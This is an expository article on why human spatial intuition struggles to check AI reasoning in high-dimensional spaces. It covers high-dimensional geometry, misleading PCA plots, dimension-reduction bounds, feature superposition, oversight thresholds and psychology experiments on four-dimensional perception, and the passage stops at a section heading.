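# Limits of human spatial intuition for overseeing reasoning in high-dimensional domains

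## What it means to check reasoning by picturing it

Embodied intuition is judgement that draws on the sense of space, shape and movement people acquire by living in three dimensions. People also use it in technical work. Engineers sketch forces and mathematicians imagine surfaces, and they often notice a mistake by looking at the drawing. This habit now matters for AI oversight, in which a person checks an AI system's reasoning or output well enough to catch errors. People have no experience of living in more than three dimensions, but AI systems reason about objects with four, thousands or infinitely many dimensions, and their internal states are points in spaces with thousands of dimensions.

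Someone standing in the hall can usually judge at a glance whether a sofa will fit through a door, perhaps after imagining it tipped on its end. In geometric terms, the sofa fits if the region it sweeps through does not overlap the region the door frame fills. The same question can be asked about two regions of a space with 4,096 dimensions, but nobody can answer it by picturing the regions. Such spaces are ordinary in AI. The language models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B both work with lists of 4,096 numbers, according to *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). One region might hold the states in which a model is about to refuse a request, and the other the states in which it is handling a medical question.

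A computer may still be able to calculate it. If the regions are balls with centres *a* and *b* and radii *r* and *s*, they overlap exactly when

√((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₄₀₉₆ − b₄₀₉₆)²) ≤ r + s.

Real regions are rarely balls, though, and a person reading the result still has to trust that someone described the right regions.

Judging by eye has limits in three dimensions too. In *Throwing a Sofa Through the Window*, Halperin, Sharir and Yehuda (2021) worked out when a regular tetrahedron with edges of length 1 can pass through a round window. If the window's diameter is at least 1, the tetrahedron can pass through in a straight line. Between about 0.9014 and 1 it has to change direction, between about 0.8956 and 0.9014 it also has to rotate, and below that it cannot pass. The range of diameters where rotation is needed is less than a hundredth of an edge length wide, too narrow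 for anyone to find by eye.

### The basic terms

A *dimension* is one of the independent numbers needed to specify a point or a state. Three numbers fix the position of a lamp in a room. A weather station that logs temperature, pressure, humidity and wind speed produces points in a four-dimensional space, which people don't usually try to picture.

The *ambient dimension* of a shape is the number of coordinates of the surrounding space, and its *intrinsic dimension* is the number needed to specify a position on the shape itself. A railway line through the mountains lies in three-dimensional space, but a train's position on it can be specified by one number, the distance along the track from the terminus.

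A *projection* is a rule that turns points with many coordinates into points with few, usually two or three, so that people can draw them. A shadow is a familiar example. If the rule drops the third coordinate, (2, 5, 1) and (2, 5, 9) both become (2, 5), and a reader can't tell them apart in the drawing.

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) projects data onto the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. The first direction captures as much variation as any single direction can, and each later one captures as much as possible of what remains. Analysts then plot the first two or three, as *Multivariate Analysis of Functional Metagenomes* explains. For the heights and arm spans of a thousand adults, the first direction would roughly track overall size, and the second would pick out people with unusually long or short arms for their height. Two other popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP,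 bend and stretch the data to fit the page.

An *activation* is the list of numbers a neural network holds at one step of its computation. Researchers treat this list as a point in a high-dimensional space. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one list per token through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 points in 4,096 dimensions, counting one per token after each layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes the list as a shared channel, called the *residual stream*, that each layer reads from and adds its output to.

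A *feature* is a direction or region in activation space that researchers link to a concept. Barez and colleagues require that the feature's activity predict the concept and causally affect how the model expresses it. In the simplest case, the feature is a direction φ, and the dot product φ·h measures how strongly the activation h contains it. With φ = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 4) scores 5 and the activation (4, −3) scores 0, although both have the same length. Some features are curves or surfaces, which researchers call feature manifolds.

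A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a trained tool that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. This is written h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the dictionary's features and almost every entry of z is zero. The dictionary is large because many researchers suspect that models store far more features than they have dimensions, though Barez and colleagues consider this still unproven for large language models. The SAE in *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026) takes in 4,096 numbers and has a dictionary of 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time. A person can then read 32 entries instead of 4,096 numbers, provided someone has worked out what the entries mean.

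### Three things people call high-dimensional

A protein molecule is complicated, but it sits in ordinary three-dimensional space, so embodied intuition applies to it directly. A chemist can turn a model of it around, look into a pocket on its surface and see that two atoms are too close together. People call the molecule high-dimensional because it has thousands of atoms, and describing their positions takes three coordinates for each one.

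The space of an object's possible arrangements can have more than three dimensions. A rigid sofa has six degrees of freedom, three for its position and three for its orientation, so each placement of the sofa is one point in a six-dimensional space. Halperin and colleagues restate the problem of moving a sofa through a window in these terms. The placements wholly on one side of the window form one region and those wholly on the other side form another, and the sofa can get through if both regions belong to the same connected piece of the collision-free space. Every joint in an object adds at least one dimension.

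If the shape can also vary, the number of dimensions becomes infinite. The moving sofa problem, which Leo Moser published in 1966, is to find the largest flat shape that can be moved around a right-angled corner in a corridor one unit wide. *Improved upper bounds in the moving sofa problem* (2017) treats it as an optimisation in an infinite-dimensional space of shapes, although a person can draw the corridor and any one sofa on paper.

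A point in an abstract space of numbers, such as a network's activations, doesn't correspond to a physical scene. The sofa's six-dimensional space can't be drawn whole, but each point in it represents one sofa at one angle in one doorway, and a person can inspect these scenes one by one. Activation space may not even have natural axes. Barez and colleagues point out that no operation in the residual stream singles out the individual coordinates, so one could rotate all the axes together and still describe the same computation. Anyone who draws such a space has to choose a viewpoint, then find and test features to work out what the drawing means.

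### What a picture can do

Philosophers of mathematics have long argued over whether a picture can prove anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Visual Thinking in Mathematics* (2015) distinguishes discovering a truth from proving it. Discovery requires a reliable and rational route to the truth. Proof also requires what the article calls transparency, which means the person is aware of the route and of why it is sound. For oversight, it helps to distinguish three uses a picture can have: suggesting an idea, exposing an error, and establishing that a claim is true.

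Suggesting is the easiest. Draw the curve xy = k for positive x and y, and the straight line x + y = 2√k. They appear to touch at a single point, x = y = √k, which suggests that of all pairs of positive numbers with product k, the equal pair has the smallest sum. This is correct, but the drawing cannot show it, because the curve might dip under the line between two crossings too close together to see. What the drawing does supply is a plan for a proof, namely to show that the curve never falls below the line. The gap between them is

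k/x − (2√k − x) = (x − √k)²/x,

which is never negative for positive x.

Pictures are also good at exposing errors, because a picture shows a particular case and a single case can refute a general claim. A famous false proof that all triangles are isosceles relies on a sketch in which an angle bisector meets the perpendicular bisector of the opposite side inside the triangle. When a triangle with unequal sides is drawn with ruler and compass, the two lines meet outside it, and the argument fails. In 1813, Augustin-Louis Cauchy tried to prove a claim about convex polygons by changing their angles one at a time. A drawing of a trapezoid shows that changing a single angle can make the polygon non-convex, which leaves a gap in his proof.

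A picture shows a particular case, which is a handicap when establishing a general claim. Any triangle on paper has definite angles, and a person may rely on those angles without noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this unwarranted generalisation as the main kind of error in visual reasoning, well ahead of inaccurate drawing. Still, some pictures can help prove a general claim. To a mathematician, a knot is a closed loop in space, and the usual diagram of the trefoil knot has three arcs and three crossings. If the arcs are coloured red, green and blue, three different colours meet at every crossing. By a theorem, if one diagram of a knot can pass a colouring test of this kind, every diagram of that knot can. A plain loop has a single arc and cannot pass, because the test requires at least two colours, so no amount of pulling will turn the trefoil into a plain loop. Looking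 at the diagram is a real part of this proof, and it works because there are only three crossings to check and a separate argument establishes what passing the test means.

If the projections of two regions don't overlap, the regions don't overlap either, because any point they shared would appear in both projections. This is as true in 4,096 dimensions as in three. If the projections do overlap, the regions may or may not. This test requires projections of the whole regions. A gap between the regions in a plot of a few thousand sampled points doesn't establish that they are separate.

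In the moving sofa problem, finding the shape and proving the claims about it came decades apart. Joseph Gerver constructed a sofa in 1992 with an area of about 2.2195. Trela (2026), in *Certified Geometry and Admissible Motion of Gerver's Sofa*, points out that a plot of it rounding the corner, however convincing, does not certify that it clears the walls at every one of infinitely many angles, when the smallest visible margin is about a thousandth of the corridor's width. Trela established the clearance with exact arithmetic on fractions. Even a perfect animation would show only that this sofa fits, not that every larger shape fails to. Baek (2024) settled that second claim with a long proof in *Optimality of Gerver's Sofa*. Baek also found that Gerver's original argument about the largest sofa had never shown that the shape is in one piece, which is easy to overlook because people always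 draw sofas in one piece.

Researchers often label a feature in a neural network by looking at the images or texts that activate it most. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cautions that a visually coherent set of images may not establish whether the feature influences what the model does. To establish that, researchers need an *intervention*, in which they change an activation and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the interpretation predicts.

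A person overseeing an AI system mostly needs pictures that expose errors or establish claims, because the system has already come up with the answer and the person has to decide whether to accept it. A picture that only makes the answer feel right may do harm if it leads the person to stop checking.

### How much an overseer has to understand

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that oversight requires a minimum of human understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. A person above it can test outputs for more than surface plausibility, reconstruct the reasoning under time pressure, and recognise when a case is outside the limits within which the system should proceed. They hold that strength in one of these capacities cannot make up for the lack of another.

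Lin and colleagues argue that people maintain a mental model of a task by working through it, and that a system that delivers finished answers deprives them of this practice. Fluent output also leads people to stop checking once an answer sounds right. The loss stays hidden while the system handles routine cases, until something goes wrong and someone has to work out which assumption failed. They therefore expect oversight to collapse abruptly at some point. They don't think more accurate AI would solve the problem, because rarer failures give people even less practice at catching them. They also doubt that explanations are enough, because people can read a rationale without being able to produce it themselves.

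This is plausible, but Lin and colleagues run no experiment and locate no threshold, so the abrupt collapse remains a conjecture. They are also not quite consistent about what the threshold requires, since they say it does not require full reconstruction of the reasoning, yet list rebuilding the reasoning chain as one of its three capacities. The difference matters greatly for high-dimensional reasoning. If an overseer has to re-create the reasoning in imagination, nobody is qualified to oversee a claim about regions in 4,096 dimensions. But people can qualify without picturing anything if they only need to be able to put the claim to a test that a false claim would fail. Anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 without knowing how someone found the factors. A proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows, extends this kind of confirmation to long arguments.

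European law seems closer to the weaker demand. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarizes Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as requiring that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-trust it, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The list does not require them to reconstruct the system's reasoning, although interpreting an output correctly may take a good deal of understanding when the output concerns a space nobody can picture.

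### The kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence help show when a picture is good enough for checking reasoning. Theorems about high-dimensional space hold for every shape that meets their conditions, so they can show that a visual intuition is bound to fail. They don't show how often people make the mistake, or whether a real model's activations meet the conditions. To measure how often people make the mistake, researchers run controlled experiments. They show people four-dimensional shapes, flattened maps of data or a network's features, and score the answers against a known truth. The results may not carry over to oversight, because volunteers rarely have a specialist's years of practice and oversight matters most where nobody knows the answer beforehand.

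Case histories from mathematics, physics and protein science involve specialists working on problems that were open at the time. But they offer no comparison, because nobody can rerun a discovery without the picture, and people retell famous successes more often than failures. The tools that people now use to read activations and check proofs show what is practical today. However, success with one model may not carry over to the next, and a tool that has raised no alarm may not have met a hard case yet.

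## Theory: what changes as the number of dimensions grows

Several everyday intuitions about balls, boxes and angles are already wrong in ten dimensions. Blum, Hopcroft and Kannan warn in *Foundations of Data Science* that such intuition can be "surprisingly off the mark" in high dimensions. Most of the standard results need little more than Pythagoras's theorem, so a reader who can't picture them can still check them by arithmetic. In the table, n is the number of dimensions.

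| | n = 3 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a ball's volume in the outer 5% of its radius | 14% | 40% | 99.4% | all but less than 10⁻⁹¹ |
| Share of a cube filled by the largest ball inside it | 52% | 0.25% | about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | below 10⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰ |
| Radius of the central ball in a packed cube of side 4 | 0.73 | 2.16 | 9 | 63 |
| Typical size of the cosine between two random directions | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.016 |

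### Where the volume goes

Shrinking a ball to 95% of its radius multiplies its volume by 0.95 for each dimension, so in n dimensions the smaller ball has 0.95ⁿ of the original volume. In three dimensions that is 86%, which leaves 14% for the outer shell. In 100 dimensions it is 0.6%, and the shell holds the other 99.4%. In 4,096 dimensions, half of a ball's volume lies in the outermost 0.017% of its radius. University of Houston's *Introduction to High Dimensional Data* gives the same argument for a set of any shape.

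The centre of a cluster of data can be unlike any of its members when there are many dimensions. In a plot on paper, the centre looks typical because the cluster is darkest there. Suppose a point has 4,096 coordinates, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability density is still highest at the centre, but there is so little volume nearby that practically every point lies about 64 away from it, give or take 0.7. The points are also nearly equally far from one another, about 90.5 apart, give or take 1. The average of many activations may likewise be unlike any activation the model produces.

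According to lecture notes from UMass Amherst, nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to its surface, and nearly all of it also lies close to the equator, whichever direction one chooses as north. These facts seem to contradict each other because, on a globe, only a thin ring satisfies both conditions, and a ring around one equator misses most of the others. But in a ball of radius 1, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to at most 1, so with 4,096 coordinates a typical one has a size of about 1/64. This holds for any choice of axes, so most points lie close to any equator chosen in advance. A slab that extends 0.05 to either side of the equator holds 7.5% of the ball's volume in three dimensions and 99.9% in 4,096.

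The centre of an n-dimensional cube of side 2 is 1 away from each face but √n away from each corner. As n grows, almost all of the cube's volume ends up outside the largest ball that fits in it, towards the corners.

A well-known example depends on this. A cube of side 4 in n dimensions is centred on the origin, with a ball of radius 1 at each of the points (±1, ±1, …, ±1). In the plane this gives four discs in a square, and in space eight balls in a box, each touching its neighbours and the walls. Another ball, centred on the origin, is just large enough to touch all the others. Their centres are √n away and their radius is 1, so the central ball has radius √n − 1. That is 0.41 in the plane and 0.73 in space, and in both cases the ball looks trapped. Cook (2024), in *Sphere spilling out*, points out that at n = 4 it is as large as the balls around it. The cube's faces are 2 away from the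 centre, so the central ball reaches them at n = 9 and sticks out from n = 10, even though 1,024 balls then surround it. From n = 1,206 its volume is larger than the cube's.

*Higher Dimensional Spheres are not spiky* rejects some people's conclusion that high-dimensional balls must be spiky. It explains the example by slicing the three-dimensional cube along its diagonal, which exposes a gap between the outer balls. The same method works in ten dimensions if the slice contains one axis and the long diagonal of the other nine. The cross-section is a rectangle 4 wide and 12 long, with four discs of radius 1 centred at (±1, ±3). The central ball appears as a disc of radius 2.16, which fits into the gap between them and sticks out of the rectangle's long sides. Anyone can draw this cross-section exactly on paper, but someone has to work out which slice to take. A slice through the centre parallel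 to a pair of axes misses all 1,024 outer balls, so it shows the central ball bulging out of a square without showing why.

### Room for nearly perpendicular directions

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. If we draw two random directions as arrows of length 1 and turn the axes so that the first arrow lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the second arrow. In n dimensions, the squares of that arrow's n coordinates add up to 1. Every coordinate has the same distribution, so each square averages 1/n, and the cosine has a typical size of 1/√n. In three dimensions this is 0.58, and the angle can be almost anything. In 4,096 dimensions it is 1/64, or 0.016, and about two pairs in three are within 0.9° of perpendicular. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which generates artificial activations from known features,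 includes an optional step that pushes the feature directions apart, but finds that random directions are already nearly perpendicular when the network is wide.

In n dimensions, at most n directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but when n is large, many more can be nearly perpendicular. According to lecture notes from Princeton University, the maximum number of directions whose pairwise angles all lie between 88° and 92° is two in the plane, three in space and at least exp(cn) in n dimensions, for some constant c > 0.

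With that little slack, c is so small that the growth becomes noticeable only in thousands of dimensions. Suppose instead that the cosines may lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so the angles may range from 84.3° to 95.7°. Each chosen direction excludes those too close to it or to its opposite, which make up at most 2·exp(−0.005n) of all directions. In 4,096 dimensions that is less than three in a billion, so there is room for at least 390 million directions. In 2,048 dimensions the same argument gives a minimum of only 14,000.

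A neural network could use this room to represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call *superposition*. According to *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), the idea arose between 2016 and 2018 in studies of word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model), and researchers demonstrated it in a small artificial network in 2022.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the smallest case, in which two features share a single number. The network adds 1 if feature A is present and subtracts 1 if feature B is present, so a positive result means A and a negative one means B. The scheme fails only if both are present, because they cancel out. If each occurs independently in 1% of inputs, this happens once in 10,000 inputs.

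A network can represent three features in a plane as arrows 120° apart. When only one is active, the network can recover its strength exactly by setting negative readings to zero. When all three are equally active, the arrows add up to zero, and no method can distinguish this from all three being absent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) arranges five features as a regular pentagon. If two neighbouring features are active at strength 1, the reading for the first is 1.31, because the second adds the cosine of 72°, about 0.31.

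Interference is much weaker in a wide network than in these small drawings. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions, another feature active at strength 1 typically disturbs a reading by 0.016. The disturbances have random signs and partly cancel, so 31 other active features shift the reading by about √31/64, or 0.09. With 1,000 others, the shift is about 0.49, half the signal. The network can therefore store a huge number of features as long as few are active at once.

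An overseer can't judge any of this from arrows drawn on paper. Thirty-two arrows drawn from one point on paper must include two that are at most 11.25° apart, but in 4,096 dimensions all 32 can be perpendicular. Well-separated arrows don't guarantee safety either, as the example of the three arrows that add up to zero shows. Shi and colleagues also give the Welch bound, which limits how far apart the directions can be. For 32,768 features in 4,096 dimensions, it implies that at least one pair has a cosine of at least 0.0146 in absolute value, about what random directions typically have.

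Such calculations show how much room there is, but not how a trained model will use it. Shi and colleagues note that the arrangement of features depends on the training objective and on which features tend to occur together. They also report evidence that some quantities in language models vary along curves, which a count of separate directions doesn't describe.

### What a flat picture has to lose

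At most three points on a flat page can all be the same distance from one another. If A and B are 1 apart, only two points on the page are at distance 1 from both, one on either side of the line AB, and those two are √3 apart, so they cannot both be included. Three-dimensional space allows at most four such points, the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and n-dimensional space allows at most n + 1.

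In any two-dimensional drawing of 10,000 equidistant points, some pair is at least 99 times as far apart as another, so a viewer will see close neighbours and distant outliers where there are none. If the drawing is scaled so that the two closest points are 1 apart, discs of radius ½ centred on the points don't overlap, and together they cover an area of 10,000 × π/4. If the two most distant points are D apart, all the discs lie within a shape of diameter at most D + 1. The area of such a shape is at most π(D + 1)²/4, the area of a disc of diameter D + 1. So D + 1 is at least 100, and D is at least 99.

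Real data can come close to this. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) mapped 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by 768 numbers from a language model. Multidimensional scaling, which is designed to preserve all the distances, produced a fuzzy map without useful structure because the original distances were all similar.

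The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that for any N points and any tolerance ε between 0 and 1, there is a linear map into a number of dimensions proportional to (ln N)/ε² that keeps every pairwise distance within a factor of 1 ± ε. That number doesn't depend on how many dimensions the points started with. A random projection preserves the distances this well with good probability.

The documentation of scikit-learn's *johnson_lindenstrauss_min_dim*, a function in a widely used software library, gives the standard bound with its constants. There ε limits the change in squared distances, and the number of dimensions r must satisfy

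r ≥ 4 ln N / (ε²/2 − ε³/3).

For N = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the numerator is 36.84 and the denominator is 0.004667, which gives 7,894 dimensions. If the 10% applies to the distances themselves, ε can rise to 0.19, and the bound falls to about 2,340. The stricter version doesn't help with 10,000 activations from Llama-3.1-8B, because they have only 4,096 dimensions to start with.

The bound is high because it has to keep the errors in all the pairwise distances small at once. A random projection into r dimensions typically changes a squared distance by a fraction √(2/r), which is 1.6% for r = 7,894. An error of 10% is over six times as large, so it is extremely rare for any one pair, but 10,000 points form about 50 million pairs. The formula provides no guarantee for a two-dimensional map on paper. It still gives about 221 dimensions even as ε approaches 1, which allows squared distances to shrink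 almost to zero or almost double.

In general, no map can do much better than a random projection. Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, proved for almost the full range of ε that some sets of N points require on the order of (log N)/ε² dimensions, even if the map can bend and stretch the space.

Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, settled the remaining cases up to a constant factor. The number of dimensions required in the worst case is of the order of the smallest of three quantities: the original number of dimensions, N − 1, and log(2 + ε²N)/ε². An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced the key construction after Jain suggested a way to restate the problem. The construction is a random walk through a space of symmetric matrices. Nobody can picture this walk when the matrices are large, but a mathematician can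 check the proof line by line.

### How PCA draws a smooth curve through noise

Researchers often track how a neural network trains by recording its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at many moments and plotting the first two principal components. The result is usually a smooth arc. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a random walk in many dimensions, whose steps favor no direction, also produces such arcs.

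Consider a random walk of T steps in n dimensions, where n is much larger than T. The steps are independent and have an average squared length of 1.

1. In so many dimensions, the random steps are nearly perpendicular to one another, and each has a length close to 1. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between the positions at times s and t is then close to |s − t|, the number of steps between them. The randomness has almost disappeared, and every such walk has practically the same shape.

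2. PCA depends only on this shape. It can work from a T × T table of dot products between positions, after subtracting the average position. The patterns that this table merely rescales, its eigenvectors, give the walk's coordinates along the principal components over time.

3. Apart from effects at the two ends, the inverse of the table has 2 along the diagonal and −1 on either side of it. Applied to a sequence of numbers, it compares each number with its two neighbours. A cosine wave keeps its form under this operation, because cos(a + b) + cos(a − b) = 2 cos b · cos a. The coordinate along the k-th component is therefore proportional to cos(πkt/T), and the inverse table multiplies this wave by 2[1 − cos(πk/T)].

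4. The variance along the k-th component is the reciprocal of that factor, which is close to T²/(π²k²) for a long walk. The reciprocals of the squares 1, 4, 9, … add up to π²/6, so the k-th component's share of the total variance is 6/(π²k²). The first component has 61%, the second 15% and the third 7%.

Plotting one of these cosine waves against another gives a Lissajous curve, the figure traced by a point that swings in two directions at once. The second component plotted against the first is a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2 cos²θ − 1. The walk had no goal and nothing happened at its halfway point, but the plot, which accounts for 76% of the variance, appears to show a path that heads steadily one way, reaches a turning point halfway through and comes back.

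Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein tested the prediction on a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. For the first five components, the predicted and observed curves generally differed by less than the width of the plotted lines. The curves kept their general shape when the steps were larger in some directions than in others. With 1,000 steps in only 1,000 dimensions, the curves were noisier but still recognisable.

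Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared a random walk with the real training of ResNet-50-v2, an image-recognition network with about 25 million parameters, over 150,000 steps. PCA on all the parameters was infeasible, so they first randomly projected them into 30,000 dimensions. The plots from the middle of training strongly resembled those of a random walk, except that the first component held more of the variance. This excess suggests that the network moved in a consistent direction over long stretches. The smooth curve is not evidence of this, because a random walk also produces one.

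A later study of training, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), had to allow for the artefact. Carroll and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to infer a linear rule from examples and predict the next value. A network could either memorise the rules in its training set or learn a general method that also works for new rules. The researchers applied PCA to the networks' predictions throughout training. When the training set contained an intermediate number of rules, the plotted path bent towards the general method and then turned towards memorisation.

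Carroll and colleagues warn that PCA can produce such turning points without any meaningful cause. They accepted this one only because it agreed with a separate measurement, the error on new rules, which fell and then rose again. The shape of the curves also depended on which moments of training they included. Their two components held 27.5% of the variance, which isn't directly comparable with the 76% for a single random walk because their analysis combined many training runs. Still, the percentage of variance alone doesn't show whether a plot is meaningful.

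### When a picture can be faithful

The lower bounds on dimension apply to worst-case sets of points, and the calculations about clouds assume independent coordinates. Real data often fit neither description. If 10,000 activations lie on a flat plane inside a 4,096-dimensional space, PCA finds the plane and reproduces every distance exactly. De Bodt and colleagues point out that researchers in many fields find that their data have far fewer intrinsic dimensions than recorded ones. The earliest two-dimensional PCA plot they could find, from 1960, shows shell measurements of 48 turtles, which vary partly because the females are larger.

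How much a plot captures varies widely between datasets. In de Bodt and colleagues' examples, the first two components captured 49.1% of the variance for 23,800 cells from the mouse cortex, after the usual preprocessing had reduced the data to 50 dimensions. They captured 6.6% for the Wikipedia paragraphs and 5.8% for 3,450 human genotypes. Some populations overlapped in the genotype plot but separated along the third component.

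A shape with a low intrinsic dimension may still be too crumpled to flatten. For example, a single number, the time, specifies any position on the random walk, but its successive steps go in hundreds of nearly perpendicular directions, and a flat plot distorts it into a parabola.

Anyone who has the original data can measure how much a map distorts it. De Bodt and colleagues compared the original distances with those on the map, and counted how many of each point's ten nearest neighbours were still among its ten nearest on the map. PCA and multidimensional scaling did best on overall distances, while t-SNE did best on neighbours. A map that is good enough for judging which points belong close together may therefore be a poor guide to how far apart the groups are.

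## Experiments on learning to perceive four dimensions

With practice, at least some people can learn to find their way in a simulated four-dimensional space. A computer can calculate what a viewer inside such a space would see, much as a video game does for three dimensions. Psychologists use these simulations to test whether people can extend their embodied intuition beyond three dimensions, as some mathematicians report having done.

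### Pointing home from the end of a maze

In *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans*, Aflalo and Graziano (2008) gave five adults a maze game to play on their own computers over several weeks. The player looks down a corridor of four straight stretches, each three to six cubes long, joined by right-angled bends. In the two-dimensional mazes the corridor bends left or right, and in the three-dimensional ones it also bends up or down. The four-dimensional mazes add bends towards "hot" or "cold", which are arbitrary names for the two directions of the fourth dimension. Things further to the hot side look redder, and those further to the cold side look bluer.

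Players can only move forwards and backwards, so at each bend they have to rotate until the next stretch lies ahead. At the end of the corridor they turn to face where they think they started, which is out of sight. The program then shows how many degrees off they were. Random pointing is off by 90° on average.

Suppose a player walks 4 cubes, turns right, walks 3, turns up, walks 5, turns towards hot and walks 6. After the first turn, the starting point is 4 cubes to the player's right instead of 4 cubes behind. Each later turn also shifts the distance directly behind the player to the side the player turns towards. At the end, the starting point is 4 cubes to the right, 3 above, 5 to the hot side and 6 behind. The straight-line distance to it is √(4² + 3² + 5² + 6²), or about 9.3 cubes.

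A player can score well without mastering the fourth dimension. In this maze, someone who forgets the first stretch but handles the other three perfectly will miss by only 26°. Aflalo and Graziano simulated a player with perfect three-dimensional skill and no four-dimensional skill, and it missed by 28° on average, so they counted only errors clearly below 28° as evidence of four-dimensional skill.

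The first player began at chance, improved within 20 runs to an error of about 46°, half the size of chance, and stayed there for another 120 runs. This plateau does not show a partial grasp of four dimensions, because three-dimensional skill alone could explain it. A second simulated player, which ignored one stretch and was as imprecise in three dimensions as this person, missed by only 38°. After about 140 runs the person's error began to fall again, and it averaged 15.7° over the last ten runs.

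| Player | Runs in 4-D mazes | Minutes in 4-D mazes | Mean error, first ten 4-D runs | Mean error, last ten 4-D runs | Mean error, last ten 3-D runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 323 | 97.2° | 15.7° | 17.0° |
| 2 | 82 | 189 | 78.6° | 15.6° | 13.3° |
| 3 | 52 | 98 | 64.3° | 7.6° | 11.6° |
| 4 | 62 | 242 | 62.1° | 16.8° | 6.6° |
| 5 | 164 | 215 | 72.5° | 28.1° | 14.8° |

Four of the five players finished well below the benchmark. They can't have memorised the routes, because the program drew each maze at random from a library of 100, and the third player needed only about 30 runs. The fifth player finished at 28.1°, almost the same as the simulated player's score. This person might have improved with more practice, or might never have learned.

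People can also get around a four-dimensional building without understanding its geometry. The Cognitive NeuroSystems Lab's *4D*, a summary of earlier experiments, describes a simulated building of 18 rooms in which people had to find a yellow box and hurry back to their starting room. They soon became faster, but they could have done so by remembering landmarks and routes. In a second set of experiments, people went from a home room through three others, then estimated the direction and distance back to the home room. Everyone improved, but only two people learned to account for every kind of four-dimensional rotation.

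Even the scores below 28° have another possible explanation. In their review of this research, *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces*, Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh (2020) report the psychologist Ranxiao Frances Wang's objection that players could solve the maze by algebra. A player could keep the tally in the example above without a mental picture, by counting cubes and applying one rule at each turn. Aflalo and Graziano argue that players could not have treated the fourth dimension as just a colour label, because every turn mixes it with the other dimensions. They are right, but the tally also accounts for this mixing, and they did not establish what strategies the players used.

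For oversight, keeping a tally may be more useful than developing a feel for the maze, because a tally works in any number of dimensions and a second person can check it on paper.

### Judging shapes

Other experiments tested people on objects instead of routes. In a 2009 virtual-reality experiment, which Ogmen and colleagues summarise, four adults viewed four-dimensional relatives of the tetrahedron as a series of three-dimensional slices. They judged the distance between two corners or the orientation of a face, and nobody told them whether they were right. The true values accounted for between 29% and 81% of the variation in their answers, depending on the person and the task, so they had picked up some information about the shapes. However, these figures don't measure accuracy, because someone who reported every distance as half its true length would score 100%.

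Wang pointed out that length is a one-dimensional property and angle a two-dimensional one, whatever space the shape is in. Wang therefore asked three adults to estimate hypervolume, the four-dimensional counterpart of volume (for a four-dimensional box, the product of its four side lengths). The participants again received no feedback, but their estimates tended to rise with the true values. Researchers disagree about whether even this task requires a four-dimensional mental picture.

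The same review describes an experiment by Miwa and colleagues with a *hypercube*, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Its eight sides are cubes. Twelve people had up to three hours to explore one in virtual reality. In one test afterwards, they saw several views of a hypercube with differently coloured sides and had to work out, for example, which colour was opposite green. Seven people got at least 70% right, three did poorly and two dropped out.

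In *Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces* (2023), He, Nguyen, Ogmen and colleagues tested whether people can tell when a moving hypercube keeps its shape. This is hard to judge because the three-dimensional projection of a rigid hypercube stretches and folds as the hypercube rotates, just as the shadow of a turning wire cube changes shape on a wall. Six students, one of them on the research team, looked into a virtual-reality headset resting on a table and saw two wire-frame objects at a time, both cubes or both hypercubes. They had three seconds to pick the rigid one.

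One student scored 55%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and the researchers excluded that student's results. With a fixed viewpoint, the other five scored between 65% and 83% on cubes and hypercubes combined. In a second experiment, these five wore the headset and could move their heads, and scored between 90% and 100%.

He and colleagues conclude that people judged hypercubes about as well as cubes. They call the ability "3 1/2 D perception" because they have no evidence that anyone experienced a full fourth dimension. But with only five participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference. When participants wore the headset, reaction times did differ between cubes and hypercubes, and the difference in accuracy narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The non-rigid objects also sheared along the three visible axes, so participants may have spotted the distortion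 in the projection without reconstructing anything in four dimensions.

### Spotting impossible hypercubes

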